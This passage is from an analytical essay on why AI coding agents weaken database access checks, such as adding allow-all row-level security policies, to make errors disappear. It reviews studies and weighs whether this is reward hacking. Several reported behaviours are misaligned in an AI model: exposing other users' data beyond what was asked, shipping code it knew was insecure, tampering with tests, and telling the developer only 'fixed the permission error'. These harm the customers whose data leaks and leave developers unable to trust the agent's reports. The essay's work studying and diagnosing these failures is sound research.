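The database schema can contain traces of earlier protection. If a table has row-level security (RLS) turned off but still has a strict policy attached, someone probably meant to protect it. That makes the first history unlikely but doesn't distinguish among the other three. A strict policy beside an allow-all policy also suggests that access was loosened later, although one careless author could have written both at once. The final code won't show that an ownership filter was deleted or that an agent replaced a strict policy with a loose one.

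Other records provide more:

| Record | Is the data open now? | Did a check exist before? | Did an error prompt the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to the live application | Yes | No | No |
| Final code and schema | Usually | Only if traces remain | No |
| Commit history | Usually | Yes, if someone committed it | Sometimes |
| Agent's log | Usually | Yes, for the sessions it covers | Yes |

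("Yes" means that the record can answer the question.)

Commit history shows the order of changes. If one migration creates the policy `own_invoices` and a later one disables row-level security (RLS), someone loosened access to the table. Many agents sign their commits, so the history may also show whether an agent made the change, and a message such as "fix permission error" suggests why.

Commit history can miss changes to access policies. An agent can write a policy, run into an error and delete the policy before committing anything, so the table appears never to have had one. An agent with a live database connection can also change a policy without editing any project files.

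An agent's log fills both of these gaps, because it contains the developer's request, the error message, each command and the test that followed. It is also the record outsiders are least likely to have, since it normally stays with the developer or the company that runs the tool. Even a complete log may not show what the owner intended, and the bookkeeper's agent lacked that information.

### The closest measurement

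When an agent tries to fix a request that an access check refused, its edit may let in someone the owner wanted to keep out. None of the figures in the rest of this section measures the share of these attempted fixes that do so. Deng and colleagues come closest, because they looked at how each vulnerability entered the code.

The researchers began with public GitHub repositories that showed signs of Claude Code or Lovable. They counted an application as vibe-coded if AI wrote its first commit and at least 90% of both its commits and its lines of code. That left 9,041 applications, nearly all of them websites. They then randomly sampled 200 of the 984 web applications that were live on the internet.

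Four automated audits of each application produced 11,150 raw reports, which came to 2,125 candidates after the researchers merged duplicates. An AI agent tried to confirm each candidate with a harmless request to the live site. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 1,287 that remained and kept only those they both judged exploitable. This left 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 182 of the 200 applications had at least one. Broken access control was the largest category, with 339 vulnerabilities across 64% of the applications.

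For each vulnerability, two authors read the code, the commits that produced it and any nearby comments to work out how the flaw arose. They identified eight "failure modes". One of these, "function-fix side effects", covers cases in which someone cleared a visible error by weakening or bypassing a security control. It accounts for 100 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities (8.4%). The researchers rated 77 of the 100 as high or critical in severity, and most fall under broken access control.

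Their example is a login page that failed with a Supabase authentication error. The fix added a second login route that accepted a username and password written into the code. The original login check stayed in place, as the strict policy does when an allow-all policy is added beside it, but anyone who found the new route could bypass the check.

The category covers more than loosened access checks. For example, it includes relaxed cross-site settings, which control what other websites may do through a visitor's browser. Deng and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 are loosened access checks, so these make up an unknown part of the 8.4% share of vulnerabilities.

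The count of 100 could also be too low or too high. It could be too low because a repository doesn't normally contain the developer's conversation with the agent. If an agent dropped a check because of an error message and the commit didn't mention the error, the researchers may have put the case in another category. They acknowledge this problem for a different failure mode, in which the user's own instructions were insecure. They found only nine such cases and explain that an instruction is visible only if it survives in the repository or in a comment. The count could be too high if the researchers interpreted a commit as a repair when the agent was simply building a feature badly.

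In most of the other failure modes, the agent never added the protection. The largest, with 658 vulnerabilities (55.5%), covers cases where the agent didn't apply security rules that the request hadn't mentioned. Another 110 arose because the agent applied a security rule to only part of the code. In one application, it added a key check for a new group of routes and left 11 older handlers open. A further 50 came from postponed work. For example, one sign-in route had a comment about adding password verification later, and in the meantime it logged in anybody who typed a registered email address.

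If exposed databases like those in CVE-2025-48757 arise in the same way as the vulnerabilities in this sample, their access checks were much more likely never added than removed. This is only a starting guess, since the 658 cases include many flaws unrelated to access, but it is a reason not to assume removal when a case's history is unknown.

The sample covers only open-source projects from two tools, and one of the auditing programs, Claude Code, had also written many of the applications. There is no comparison group of human developers. People make the same edit, as the developer in the help-forum question about failed inserts did, but it is unknown whether agents make it more often.

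### Replaying the repairs

Deng and colleagues also ran an experiment on 70 of the vulnerabilities, nine of which were function-fix side effects. They restored each project to its state just before the flaw appeared, asked a new agent for the same functionality, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back.

The baseline agent used GPT-5.6-Terra, OpenAI's mid-sized GPT-5.6 model, and a short prompt of the kind a non-expert would write. The researchers changed one thing at a time and ran every version three times on every target, so each version had 210 runs, 27 of them on function-fix targets. The table shows the number of runs in which the flaw returned.

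| Version | Function-fix targets (27 runs) | All targets (210 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13 (48%) | 54 (26%) |
| Added security guidance for the agent | 7 (26%) | 25 (12%) |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 11 (41%) | 83 (40%) |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 10 (37%) | 55 (26%) |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 9 (33%) | 48 (23%) |
| Prompt asks for production-ready code | 7 (26%) | 23 (11%) |
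| Prompt gives detailed technical instructions | 15 (56%) | 96 (46%) |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 11 (41%) | 50 (24%) |

At baseline, function-fix side effects recurred more often than any of the other six failure modes in the experiment. The researchers chose these nine situations because an agent had already gone wrong in them, so the 48% is not an estimate of how often an agent loosens a check when someone asks for a repair.

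The replays show that the original errors, made by Claude Code and Lovable, were not one-off accidents. A different company's model, put in the same position, produced the same kind of flaw in about half of its attempts.

Model strength seems to matter less for these nine function-fix targets than for the rest. Over all 70 targets, the weaker model reintroduced 83 flaws and the baseline 54, but on the function-fix targets the weaker model did slightly better. That would make sense if the problem were the agent's priorities rather than its security knowledge, and Deng and colleagues do classify this failure mode as one of priorities. But nine targets are far too few to establish this, and even the largest improvement in that column, from 13 runs to 7, could be due to chance.

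Across all 70 targets, in 22% of the combinations of target and version, some of the three identical runs were secure and others were not. A developer who gets a secure repair on one try therefore has little evidence that the same prompt will produce another.

The paper also analyzes the logs of the 434 runs in which a flaw returned. In 90 of them (21%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the security risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment in place of a fix. The paper doesn't report how many of the 90 were function-fix cases. The other logs contain no such acknowledgement, but this is weaker evidence of whether the agent recognized the risk, since an agent doesn't write down everything that influences its output.

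### Vulnerabilities that a repair introduces

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, studied "silent failures", patches that pass the available functional checks but are still insecure. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Each task was either to write a secure version of insecure code or to patch a known vulnerability in a real project.

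The runs produced 1,030 usable results. Automatic screening flagged 252 results that had passed the functional checks, and manual review confirmed 170 silent failures. In 82 of these, the agent left out a protection that the task needed, and in 36 it added one that an attacker could get around. In the remaining 52, the repair introduced a new vulnerability.

Most of those 52 vulnerabilities are probably not loosening edits. Ten were passwords or signing keys written into the code, and one was in a test file. Thirty-two were in configuration and only seven in authentication code. Twenty-seven began at the design stage in ChatDev and MetaGPT, two frameworks that imitate a software team by giving agents separate roles. These frameworks generate extra configuration files and build scripts, which contained some of the new vulnerabilities. Bai and colleagues give no count of access checks that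 an agent weakened or removed.

Their screening would probably have missed many such edits anyway. It relied on Bandit, a program that searches Python code for known insecure patterns, and on a score that rises when user input reaches a dangerous operation such as a shell command. A query that has lost its `owner_id` condition is still ordinary Python, and an allow-all policy is written in SQL, which Bandit doesn't scan.

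The agents were also under a different kind of pressure, because every task was about making code more secure, whereas the bookkeeper's developer wanted an error message gone. Agents would probably loosen more checks in the second situation, but this experiment can't show whether they do. The figure of 52 out of 1,030 also isn't a frequency for repairs in general, because after the first round the researchers chose tasks to fill out their categories, not to get a representative sample.

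The result about reviewers does apply here. Some of the frameworks include a reviewer, a separate agent that inspects the patch before delivery, and in the confirmed cases it rarely flagged the security problem. In one task, the planning agent forgot to restrict which files a user could request, the coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the patch after checking that all the functions were there. The researchers selected cases in which the flaw had reached the final patch, so we can't tell from them how many flaws the reviewers caught.

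DryRun Security, a company that sells code review, ran a smaller test and reported a vulnerability in 26 of 30 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). That total covers vulnerabilities in general, so, like the 91% of applications with a vulnerability in Deng and colleagues' sample, it shows that agents often produce insecure code but not how often they undo a working protection.

### Working behaviour that a later request breaks

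Loosening an access check is a kind of regression, a change that breaks something that used to work, because the code stops refusing requests it used to refuse correctly. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured regressions on a large scale with recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The study used 280 chains of 20 requests each, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent receives each request in a fresh conversation and works on the code left from the previous one. After each submission, hidden tests based on the original developers' tests check the new feature and all earlier ones. The agent never sees the results. Many people use coding agents in a similar way, making one request after another and rarely reading the code in between.

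After 20 requests, the ten models left a fully working project in 51% of attempts on average. The failures built up slowly. In their first attempts at all the chains, the agents broke a previously passing test in 1,403 of 55,545 requests (2.5%). In 1,153 of those cases, every test of the new feature passed, so a developer who tried only that feature would have seen it work. Depending on the model, 23% to 43% of attempts at a whole chain included at least one such break.

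Cuadron and Gupta also had a language model assign a cause to each of the 4,787 failed requests. It attributed 44% of the first failures in a chain, and 28% of all failures, to an agent breaking behaviour that the request hadn't asked it to change. These shares are approximate, because two models that labelled the same cases in an earlier round chose the same label only 55% of the time.

The agents usually broke their own earlier work. Of 1,251 regressions with a broken test that the model labelled this way, 1,111 involved a test from an earlier request in the same chain. In one case, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators (wrappers that modify a function) that it had added for a previous request. It looked through the project's history for behaviour it should preserve, saw that the decorators had only appeared in the latest commit, and concluded that no earlier contract existed. It redesigned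 them, and two tests failed.

An agent could also loosen or remove an ownership filter added in yesterday's session, since today's session has the code but not the conversation that explains it. The benchmark doesn't test for this. Its hidden tests check whether the software serves its developers' purposes, so the 2.5% doesn't measure how often agents loosen access checks. If an agent loosened one and no test checked that unauthorized requests were refused, the benchmark would record a success.

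In another experiment, the researchers told the agent after each failed request that verification had failed, with no other detail, and gave it one chance to repair the code. Most models benefited, and average completion rose from 51% to 59%. But some repairs broke things that had been working, and the share of chains with a broken test rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model. The bookkeeper's developer gave the agent a similar instruction when he pasted in an error message and asked for a fix.

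The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but they mostly tested the code they had just written. As a result, requests they submitted after a passing run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% against 8.6%).

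## Why a loosened check passes the tests

The agents in Cuadron and Gupta's study ran tests before almost every submission, and the bookkeeper's agent reloaded her page before it reported success. More tests of this kind would not have exposed that agent's allow-all policy. A positive test, which checks that a permitted request succeeds, can show that a rule is too strict but not that it is too loose. A correct policy and one that lets everybody in would both pass any number of these tests.

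### Positive tests and the set of permitted requests

An application's access rules define a set A of triples (caller, operation, row), such as (Ana, read, invoice 1). A triple is in A if the application lets that caller perform that operation on that row. Let I be the set of triples the owner intends to allow, and T the set of all triples. Correct rules make A equal to I. An allow-all policy for every command and role makes A equal to T, provided the grants don't block any operation.

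A positive test takes a triple from I, sends the request and passes if the request succeeds. If P is the set of triples that a whole test suite tries, the suite passes exactly when

P ⊆ A

Suppose an edit loosens an access check so that it allows more requests, including all the ones it allowed before. Every test that checks that a request is allowed will still pass if it passed before the edit. Even a policy that allows all requests will pass a suite made up only of such tests, including a suite that tries every request that should be allowed.

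Ana, Ben and the visitor make 12 caller-row pairs for reading, and the owner intends to allow 4. A developer who tests those 4 has written every positive test there is for reading. Each of the other 8 pairs can still be open or closed, so 2⁸ = 256 different sets of permissions pass the suite, and only one of them is correct. A negative test settles one more pair and halves the number, to 128 after the first test and to 1 after the eighth. (Most loosening edits open many pairs at once, so in practice a few well-chosen negative tests catch them.)

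A bug report is itself a positive test. The bookkeeper's complaint adds one triple to P, and T contains that one as well.

Measuring test coverage doesn't catch a loosened check. Coverage tools record which lines of code ran during the tests, and a query's ownership filter runs every time a test user opens their own invoice. The tool therefore counts the filter as tested, even though no test checks that it hides other users' invoices. If an agent deletes the filter, coverage stays at 100% and every test still passes.

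Negative tests check that the application refuses forbidden requests. An application that refuses every request passes all of them, so a developer also needs positive tests, which check that permitted requests succeed. Users supply positive tests whenever they complain that a permitted request failed, but somebody has to think of the negative ones.

### Tests that expect an exact list

The argument so far applies to tests that check only whether the request succeeds. Many tests also compare the result with an expected value, and row-level security changes results by filtering them. Suppose a test logs in as Ana, requests all invoices and expects exactly her three. Under an allow-all policy, the database also returns Ben's invoice and the test fails. This test is partly negative, because expecting exactly three rows includes expecting that (Ana, read, Ben's invoice) is not in A.

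Application code can also expose a loosened policy by accident. A settings page might request "the profile" and rely on row-level security to return only the user's own row. Once a policy admits every row, the page receives several profiles where it expected one, and a developer would notice when it breaks or shows the wrong person's details.

A test against an exact list catches a loosened policy only under certain conditions. The query can't have its own filter, which the query behind Ana's page has. The test has to compare the whole list, since a test that only checks for invoice 1 in the result will still pass. It also has to connect as a role that the policies apply to, which rules out the `postgres` connection that agents often use. Even then, the test covers only Ana. If an agent adds an allow-all policy for the anonymous role alone, her list stays the same while the visitor can read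 all four invoices.

The table must also contain a row that Ana may not see. A development database often has a single user, the developer, who created every row while trying out the application. If Ana is that user, her exact list looks like this:

| Rule | Rows Ana gets when she is the only user | Rows Ana gets after Ben adds an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Own invoices only | 3 | 3 |
| Any logged-in user | 3 | 4 |
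| Allow-all policy | 3 | 4 |

In the one-user database, Ana is entitled to every row, so the correct policy and the allow-all policy give her the same access, and no test that logs in as Ana can tell them apart. A request without a login could, because it returns nothing under the correct policy and three rows under the allow-all one, but a developer who checks the page while logged in never sends that request. An agent that writes its own test can miss the difference in the same way if it sets up only one user and one invoice.

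### Safety properties and fail-safe defaults

Computer scientists call a statement like "nobody outside a firm can read the firm's invoices" a safety property, which states that some bad event never happens. If a system violates a safety property, the violation occurs at a definite moment and nothing later undoes it. The bookkeeper's request is a liveness property, which states that something good eventually happens, in this case that her colleague's invoice appears.

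Safety properties matter in security because of a theorem by the computer scientist Fred Schneider. As Basin et al. (2012) summarise it, a mechanism that enforces a policy by watching a program run can enforce only safety properties. Access rules are safety properties, and the slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* give the example of a rule that only Alice may read something. Row-level security works much like the mechanism in the theorem, although it usually leaves out forbidden rows instead of stopping the program. So a database can enforce the owner's rule. But PostgreSQL enforces whichever policies the table has, and after the agent's edit it enforces the allow-all policy just as reliably.

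The definition also explains why tests can pass after an access check is loosened. A run refutes a safety property only if it contains the bad event. If every test requests only rows that its caller may see, no forbidden read occurs, even with RLS switched off. A monitor with a perfect specification of the owner's intentions would therefore find no violation in the run.

Saltzer and Schroeder described the same asymmetry in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless some rule grants it. They argued that a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to shut out someone who should get in, and the owner soon hears about it, whereas a mistake in a rule that excludes people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

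PostgreSQL's default deny follows this principle, and it worked as intended in the bookkeeper's case. Whoever wrote the policy had forgotten about colleagues, so the database denied her access, and she complained within minutes. The agent then replaced this safe, visible failure with one that produced no error. Default deny protects an owner when a developer forgets to write a policy, but it can't help when an agent writes one that admits everyone.

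When a loosened check exposes data, users have little reason to report it because it doesn't block their work, as Xiang (2021) points out in *Detecting Access Control Misconfigurations with Change Validation*. He cites an IBM figure that companies take an average of 207 days to identify a data breach of any kind. Many programs that search for faulty configuration can miss the problem too, because they look for crashes, exceptions or poor performance, and overly broad permissions cause none of these.

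*Multiview*, a study by Shen, Shan and Zhou of how administrators diagnose refused requests, likewise observes that users report denials but rarely report excess access. Over a series of repairs, this one-sided feedback can keep A growing, because each complaint gives someone a reason to enlarge it and no ordinary event gives anyone a reason to shrink it until an attacker or auditor finds the opening.

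### The cheapest repair that works

None of this explains why an agent would choose to open the table to everyone when so many smaller sets also pass the tests. Part of the answer is probably the cost of the correct repair. For the bookkeeper it might look like this:

```sql
create policy same_firm on invoices
  for select to authenticated
  using (firm_id in (
    select m.firm_id from members m
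    where m.user_id = (select auth.uid())));
```

To write a correct check, the agent has to know that `firm_id` is the column that ties an invoice to a firm, that the `members` table records who works where, and that `user_id` in that table holds login IDs, not profile IDs. It also has to know that the owner wants colleagues to read each other's invoices, but perhaps not to edit them. The agent can look up the first three facts, but what the owner wants isn't in the schema, so the agent has to ask or guess.

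Even a correct policy can fail on the first try. Policy conditions run with the caller's rights, so if the policies on `members` hide the bookkeeper's own membership from her, the subquery finds nothing and the page stays empty. The agent can't tell from the page alone whether it wrote the wrong rule or something else is blocking access.

An allow-all policy needs the name of the table and nothing else. It also works against many different faults, so the agent doesn't have to find out which one it is facing:

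| Fault behind the failing read | What the correct repair requires | Does an allow-all policy clear it? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy leaves out colleagues | The sharing rule and the membership table | Yes |
| The policy compares a login ID with a profile ID | Which ID the owner column holds | Yes |
| The policy looks for the firm ID in the wrong part of the token | Which part only the server can write | Yes |
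| The user's session has expired | How the login code renews it | Yes, if the anonymous role has the read grant |
| The role lacks a grant | Which role needs which operation | No |

An allow-all policy is also so broad that its success doesn't show which of the four faults caused the failure, whereas the success of a narrow repair is some evidence that the agent diagnosed the fault correctly. The real fault is still in the code. If the session had expired, for instance, the login bug will reappear wherever else the application needs to know who the user is.

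An agent that stops at its first success will also end up with loosening edits more often than it tries them. Some invented numbers show by how much. Suppose the narrow policy depends on four facts and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time. A narrow attempt then works 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time, while the allow-all policy always works. If the agent tries the allow-all policy on only one attempt in ten, the share of sessions that end with it is

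0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.41) ≈ 0.21

The stopping rule alone has doubled the agent's small inclination to loosen the check. If the agent gets each fact right only 60% of the time, the share rises to 46%. This calculation treats every attempt as independent, whereas a real agent learns from its failures, which should help it find the narrow repair sooner. But with RLS, the agent can often learn little from a failure, because a query returns the same empty list whether the policy has the wrong column or the wrong ID.

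Nobody has measured these probabilities for real agents. But the differences in length and required knowledge are clear from the SQL, and anyone who wanted to get rid of the error quickly would be tempted by the easier option.

### Explanations from training

Other proposed causes concern what language models learned before they saw the developer's project. Of these, public advice has the most evidence behind it. Models learn from large amounts of internet text, including forums where people ask about these errors. According to the Internet Society, a study of Stack Overflow posts about cloud services found that authentication and access control was the most common challenge.

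Some answers on such forums are bad. Shen and colleagues describe a question about a refused request on Apache, a widely used web server, whose top-voted answer is to disable Apache's access control completely. Other popular answers they found let every user on a machine read or pass through a whole tree of folders. Supabase's guide to empty results recommends turning RLS off, though only as a diagnostic step.

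Shen and colleagues mention earlier research tools that recommended repairs based on past ones. For one refused request, such a tool proposed granting full privileges to every user of the system. It wasn't a language model, but it shows how a program that imitates common fixes can pick up a common bad one. No study yet connects a coding agent's edits that loosen access checks to the advice in its training data, so the link remains a reasonable inference.

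A second explanation is that developers train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers. If those people mostly check whether the code runs, they will approve an allow-all policy that makes the page load, and may mark down a careful answer that asks who should be able to read the invoices. This is conjecture. Confirming it would take data on how such people rated actual repairs of access checks, and the companies that hold this data haven't published it.

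The third is reinforcement learning on tests, in which a model attempts many programming tasks, a program scores each attempt by running tests, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. By the set argument, if the tests for a task are all positive, the allow-all policy and the correct policy get the same score, so training on that score can't make the model prefer the correct one. If the model also finds the allow-all policy more often, because it requires less knowledge, training will reward it more often. Whether that happens depends on how many training tasks involve access checks and how many of their tests are negative, and there are no public figures for either.

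In Deng and colleagues' replays, fewer function-fix flaws came back when the prompt asked for production-ready code. If that drop isn't due to chance, the model could write the safer repair but didn't do so by default. This finding fits all of these explanations, so we can't use it to tell where the default came from.

### How administrators handle the same errors

People were loosening access checks long before coding agents existed. The main study is *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* by Xu and colleagues (2017), which examined cases where a system had wrongly refused someone and an administrator had to let that person in. *From Paranoia to Compliance*, by Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues, describes the sample as 486 real cases, some of them from Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Shen and colleagues report that the repair introduced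 a security misconfiguration in 38.1% of the cases.

Many administrators who didn't understand a refusal changed one setting after another until the request went through, and some of these changes granted more access than the request needed. Xu and colleagues argue that poor feedback is a fundamental reason for this. They also found that many programs leave helpful information out of the messages they print when they refuse access. An empty list from PostgreSQL is an extreme case, because it doesn't show that access was refused.

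The sample behind the 38.1% draws on forums, where people tend to ask for help after failing to solve a problem themselves. It probably contains harder cases and less experienced administrators than everyday work does, so the figure is not a rate for administrators in general.

Shen and colleagues tested the same behaviour under controlled conditions. They gave five problems based on real cases to 20 people, 11 of them professionals and 9 graduate students in computer science. Each participant worked in a virtual machine with access to the logs, the configuration files and a search engine. A security expert judged whether each repair was safe in its context. For two or three of the problems, each participant also got a report from Multiview, a program that finds the rules behind a refusal, lists narrow ways to allow the request, and shows who else would gain access under each.

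Of the 50 repairs made without the report, 22 (44%) were insecure, compared with 1 of 50 (2%) made with it. Participants also finished 62% faster on average when they had the report.

The problem that led to the most insecure repairs resembles the bookkeeper's. A student volunteer in graduate admissions could not open this year's applications because the server admitted only admissions officers to that folder. Seven of the ten people without the report got it wrong. Four added the volunteer to the officers' group, which also gave access to financial records in other folders. Two gave every student access, and two loosened the file permissions, which hadn't caused the refusal. (One person could make several mistakes.) The agents' edits include the same three kinds of mistake: giving the right person too many rights, giving rights to too many people, and changing a check that wasn't the cause.

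An accurate error message isn't enough if the most accessible advice about it is bad, which complicates Xu and colleagues' argument about feedback. In one case, a web server lacked permission to pass through a folder, and the error message stated that search permission was missing somewhere on the path. Half of the unaided participants still made an insecure repair. Three of them had searched for the message and copied a forum command that opened the folders to every user on the machine. The Multiview report went further by listing the narrow repairs and their consequences, but it still failed once, with a participant who ignored the part about consequences.

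The study is small, and its participants weren't responsible for a real system or answerable to its users. But it shows that people, who aren't trained on visible tests or user ratings, make the same kind of repair when a narrower fix is hard to find. Model training may still help explain why agents loosen checks, but the behavior can occur without it. Whether agents loosen checks more or less often than administrators is unknown.

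### When nobody reads the edit

Some of the pressures on administrators are weaker for an agent. Xiang and Shen and colleagues both blame time pressure, since an administrator often has a colleague who can't work until the problem is fixed. An agent can read every policy on a table in seconds, and it could send Ben's request as easily as Ana's. But it usually knows less about the organisation. An administrator at the university probably knows that admissions officers can see financial records, or can ask a colleague.

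The larger difference is that after the repair, an administrator who opened a folder to everyone knows he did it, because he typed the command himself. He may feel uneasy, mention it to a colleague, or come back the next day to tighten it, and he is likely to remember it if data leaks. A developer who reads only the agent's closing message, "fixed the permission error", doesn't know that the agent opened the table. The agent has no memory of it either if its next session starts without the earlier conversation.

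The administrators in forum threads had also described their problem in public, where a stranger could object to a dangerous answer. When an agent proposes an allow-all policy and applies it in the same minute, nobody can object unless the tool asks for approval and the developer reads the SQL before approving it.

A model that tends to loosen checks can affect far more systems than one careless administrator, because thousands of developers may use it. They won't all get the same policy, since one prompt can produce different repairs, but the model has the same tendency in every project it works on. Many of those projects have owners who have never heard of row-level security and wouldn't recognise the problem even if they read the edit.

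## Whether this is reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a stated or measured objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The bookkeeper's agent appears to have done that. The developer wanted her page to load, and the agent's change made it load but also made every customer's invoices public. But a vague request, a misunderstanding of PostgreSQL or a misleading database connection could each have led to the same line of SQL. Whether this counts as reward hacking matters mainly because these causes need different remedies. A clearer instruction helps with a vague request, but it may do little about a model that has learned to make errors disappear by any means.

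Under the broad definition, an edit that loosens an access check usually counts as reward hacking. Many people also take the term to imply that the model knew the edit was unsafe, or that its training had rewarded such edits, but the evidence for either is much weaker.

### Specification gaming

A closely related term is specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over, which raised that face without stacking anything.

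Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification for this, not the learning algorithm. A designer can easily forget a criterion, such as that the block must stay the right way up, and the remaining criteria are then easier to satisfy with a useless solution than a useful one. The developer who wrote "Fix this" likewise didn't say that strangers must still be unable to read the invoices, probably because it seemed too obvious to mention.

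The definition applies even when no computer calculates a reward, since one of the examples is a student who copies someone else's homework. So the definition covers an agent working from a typed request, but applying it requires knowing what the owner intended. Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to separate clever solutions the designer welcomes from those the designer regrets.

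In a customer-service benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 helped a customer by finding an indirect way around a rule against modifications, which the benchmark scored as a failure. Anthropic, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*, praised this as creative problem solving but added that in other contexts it could count as reward hacking. Cases involving access checks are usually easier to judge, because the people whose invoices leak didn't agree to the change.

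### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into mathematics. They compare two reward functions: the true one, which captures what the designer wants, and a proxy, which the system actually optimises. Each gives an expected score to every strategy the system could follow. (Their word for a strategy is "policy", which has nothing to do with database policies.) Write V(s) for the visible score of strategy s and W(s) for its worth to the owner. The two reward functions are hackable if there are strategies s and t with

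V(s) < V(t) and W(s) > W(t)

A system that moves from s to t then improves its score while making things worse.

Suppose a page that loads scores 1 and a broken page scores 0. The owner values a correct repair at 1, a page that stays broken at 0, and a repair that exposes everyone's invoices at −10. Under strategy s, the agent tries one narrow policy and reports failure if the page stays empty. With the invented odds used earlier, this works 41% of the time, so the expected score V(s) and the expected value to the owner W(s) are both 0.41. Under strategy t, the agent always adds the allow-all policy, so V(t) is 1 and W(t) is −10. The objective "make the page load" is hackable because switching from s to t raises V but lowers W.

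If the narrow policy always worked, both strategies would score 1, and the visible objective would have no preference between them. It favours the allow-all policy over an honest attempt only because honest attempts sometimes fail. (It would still favour the allow-all policy over leaving the page broken, so the pair would remain hackable.)

Skalse and colleagues also work out when a reward can safely leave something out. Suppose a household robot has three rooms to clean, and the owner values them equally. If the robot is rewarded for cleaning two of them, it never earns more for a result the owner likes less. If it is rewarded only for the attic, it earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both of the other rooms, though the owner would prefer the other two. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything omitted matters no more, combined, than any single thing the reward includes.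 A request to fix one page omits the privacy of every other customer, which matters far more than the page.

This definition describes a pair of objectives, so it can't show that a particular agent hacked anything. It would also count almost any request a developer types as hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that once random strategies are allowed, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all strategies alike.

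A later definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), judges a strategy by its results. The strategy counts as reward hacking if its true reward falls below that of a reference strategy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. Whether loosening an access check counts therefore depends heavily on the reference. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, people made insecure repairs 44% of the time without help and 2% of the time with a report on the consequences. An agent that made equally harmful mistakes in 20% of its repairs would be reward hacking compared with the second group but not the first. This comparison seems a reasonable way to decide whether to use the agent, but an odd way to classify what it did.

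### Training and use

If a model loosens an access check during reinforcement learning and gets a higher score for it, that is reward hacking in the literal sense. When a developer later uses the finished model, it normally gets no score for the repair, and its weights don't change. It is acting on a prompt such as "make it work" and on habits it learned in training.

Calling a deployed agent's edit "reward hacking" can mean either that the edit meets the request but defeats its purpose, or that training taught the model to make such edits. Anyone who has the diff and knows what the owner intended can check the first claim, but checking the second requires records that only the model's developers have. "Specification gaming" is the safer term for a deployed agent because it doesn't imply anything about training.

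### The resemblance to editing a test

The case for calling this reward hacking rests partly on an analogy with test-oracle tampering, a better-studied behaviour. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classifies the ways coding agents hack rewards on software tasks. Test-oracle tampering means changing whatever decides whether the code is correct, including tests, assertions and expected outputs. In one of the paper's cases, an agent acknowledged a restriction on modifying tests, then wrote a new file into the test folder.

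An access check can work like a failing test for a coding agent. It produces an error, it's stored in a file or database the agent can edit, and the error stops if the agent loosens or removes the check. A test that only confirms that permitted requests succeed will pass after either that edit or a real repair. A model that has learned to treat failing assertions as obstacles could plausibly treat access policies the same way.

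An agent that edits a test leaves the program broken, and the developer finds out on opening the page. The bookkeeper's agent delivered the page and met the request in full, but it harmed people the request didn't mention. The access check was also part of the product, whereas a test only measures the product. In this respect, loosening the check is more like a harmful side effect than a faked result. It still fits Krakovna and colleagues' definition if the intended outcome includes keeping strangers out, which for invoices it surely does. The analogy with test tampering is weaker, so statistics about tampering don't automatically apply to access checks.

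### Explanations that don't involve gaming

The simplest alternative explanation is that the request was underspecified and the agent guessed badly, but that doesn't explain why it gave everyone access to the invoices. The bookkeeper's developer never said whether colleagues may read each other's invoices, so an agent could reasonably guess either way, and a wrong guess about that would not be gaming. But no sensible reading of the request makes the invoices available to the whole internet.

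Krakovna and colleagues treat gaps in the specification as the cause of specification gaming, so underspecification isn't really a competing explanation. It conflicts only with the stronger claim that the model pursued a passing result in a way it knew the owner didn't want.

A loose policy may instead be a capability error, in which the model is wrong about what its code does. It may treat `using (true)` as applying only to logged-in users, or treat the strict policy beside it as still protecting the table. Human specialists make such mistakes too, as IndiaNIC did about `WITH CHECK`. The reported mistakes nearly all make policies too loose, but a confused model could produce this pattern even if it made policies too strict just as often, because an agent that stops at its first success replaces the too-strict policies and keeps the too-loose ones. A researcher would have to look at first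 attempts to see whether the errors lean one way.

The fault may also lie in the harness, the program around the model that supplies files, runs commands and returns the results. An agent connected to the database as `postgres` sees every row, including those the customer's request can't return, so the row-level security policy looks like the bug. Some harnesses give the agent no way to send a request as a different customer. Others, when the conversation gets long, drop the file that explains who belongs to which firm. The same model could make a correct repair with better information. Blaming its training would lead the developer to replace the model and leave the fault in the harness.

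Finally, the user may have wanted speed and accepted the risk. Someone testing an idea with made-up invoices on a private machine loses nothing by temporarily switching off row-level security. If the owner knowingly allows everyone in, the change isn't a loosening edit. But people can accept only a risk they know about, and a developer can't learn of one from the message "I fixed the permission error". A prototype can also gain real customers while its early, loose policies are still in place.

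Several of these explanations can apply to the same edit. An agent given a vague request and a misleading connection may also tend to stop at the first success, and each of these problems makes the others more harmful.

### Experiments with impossible tests

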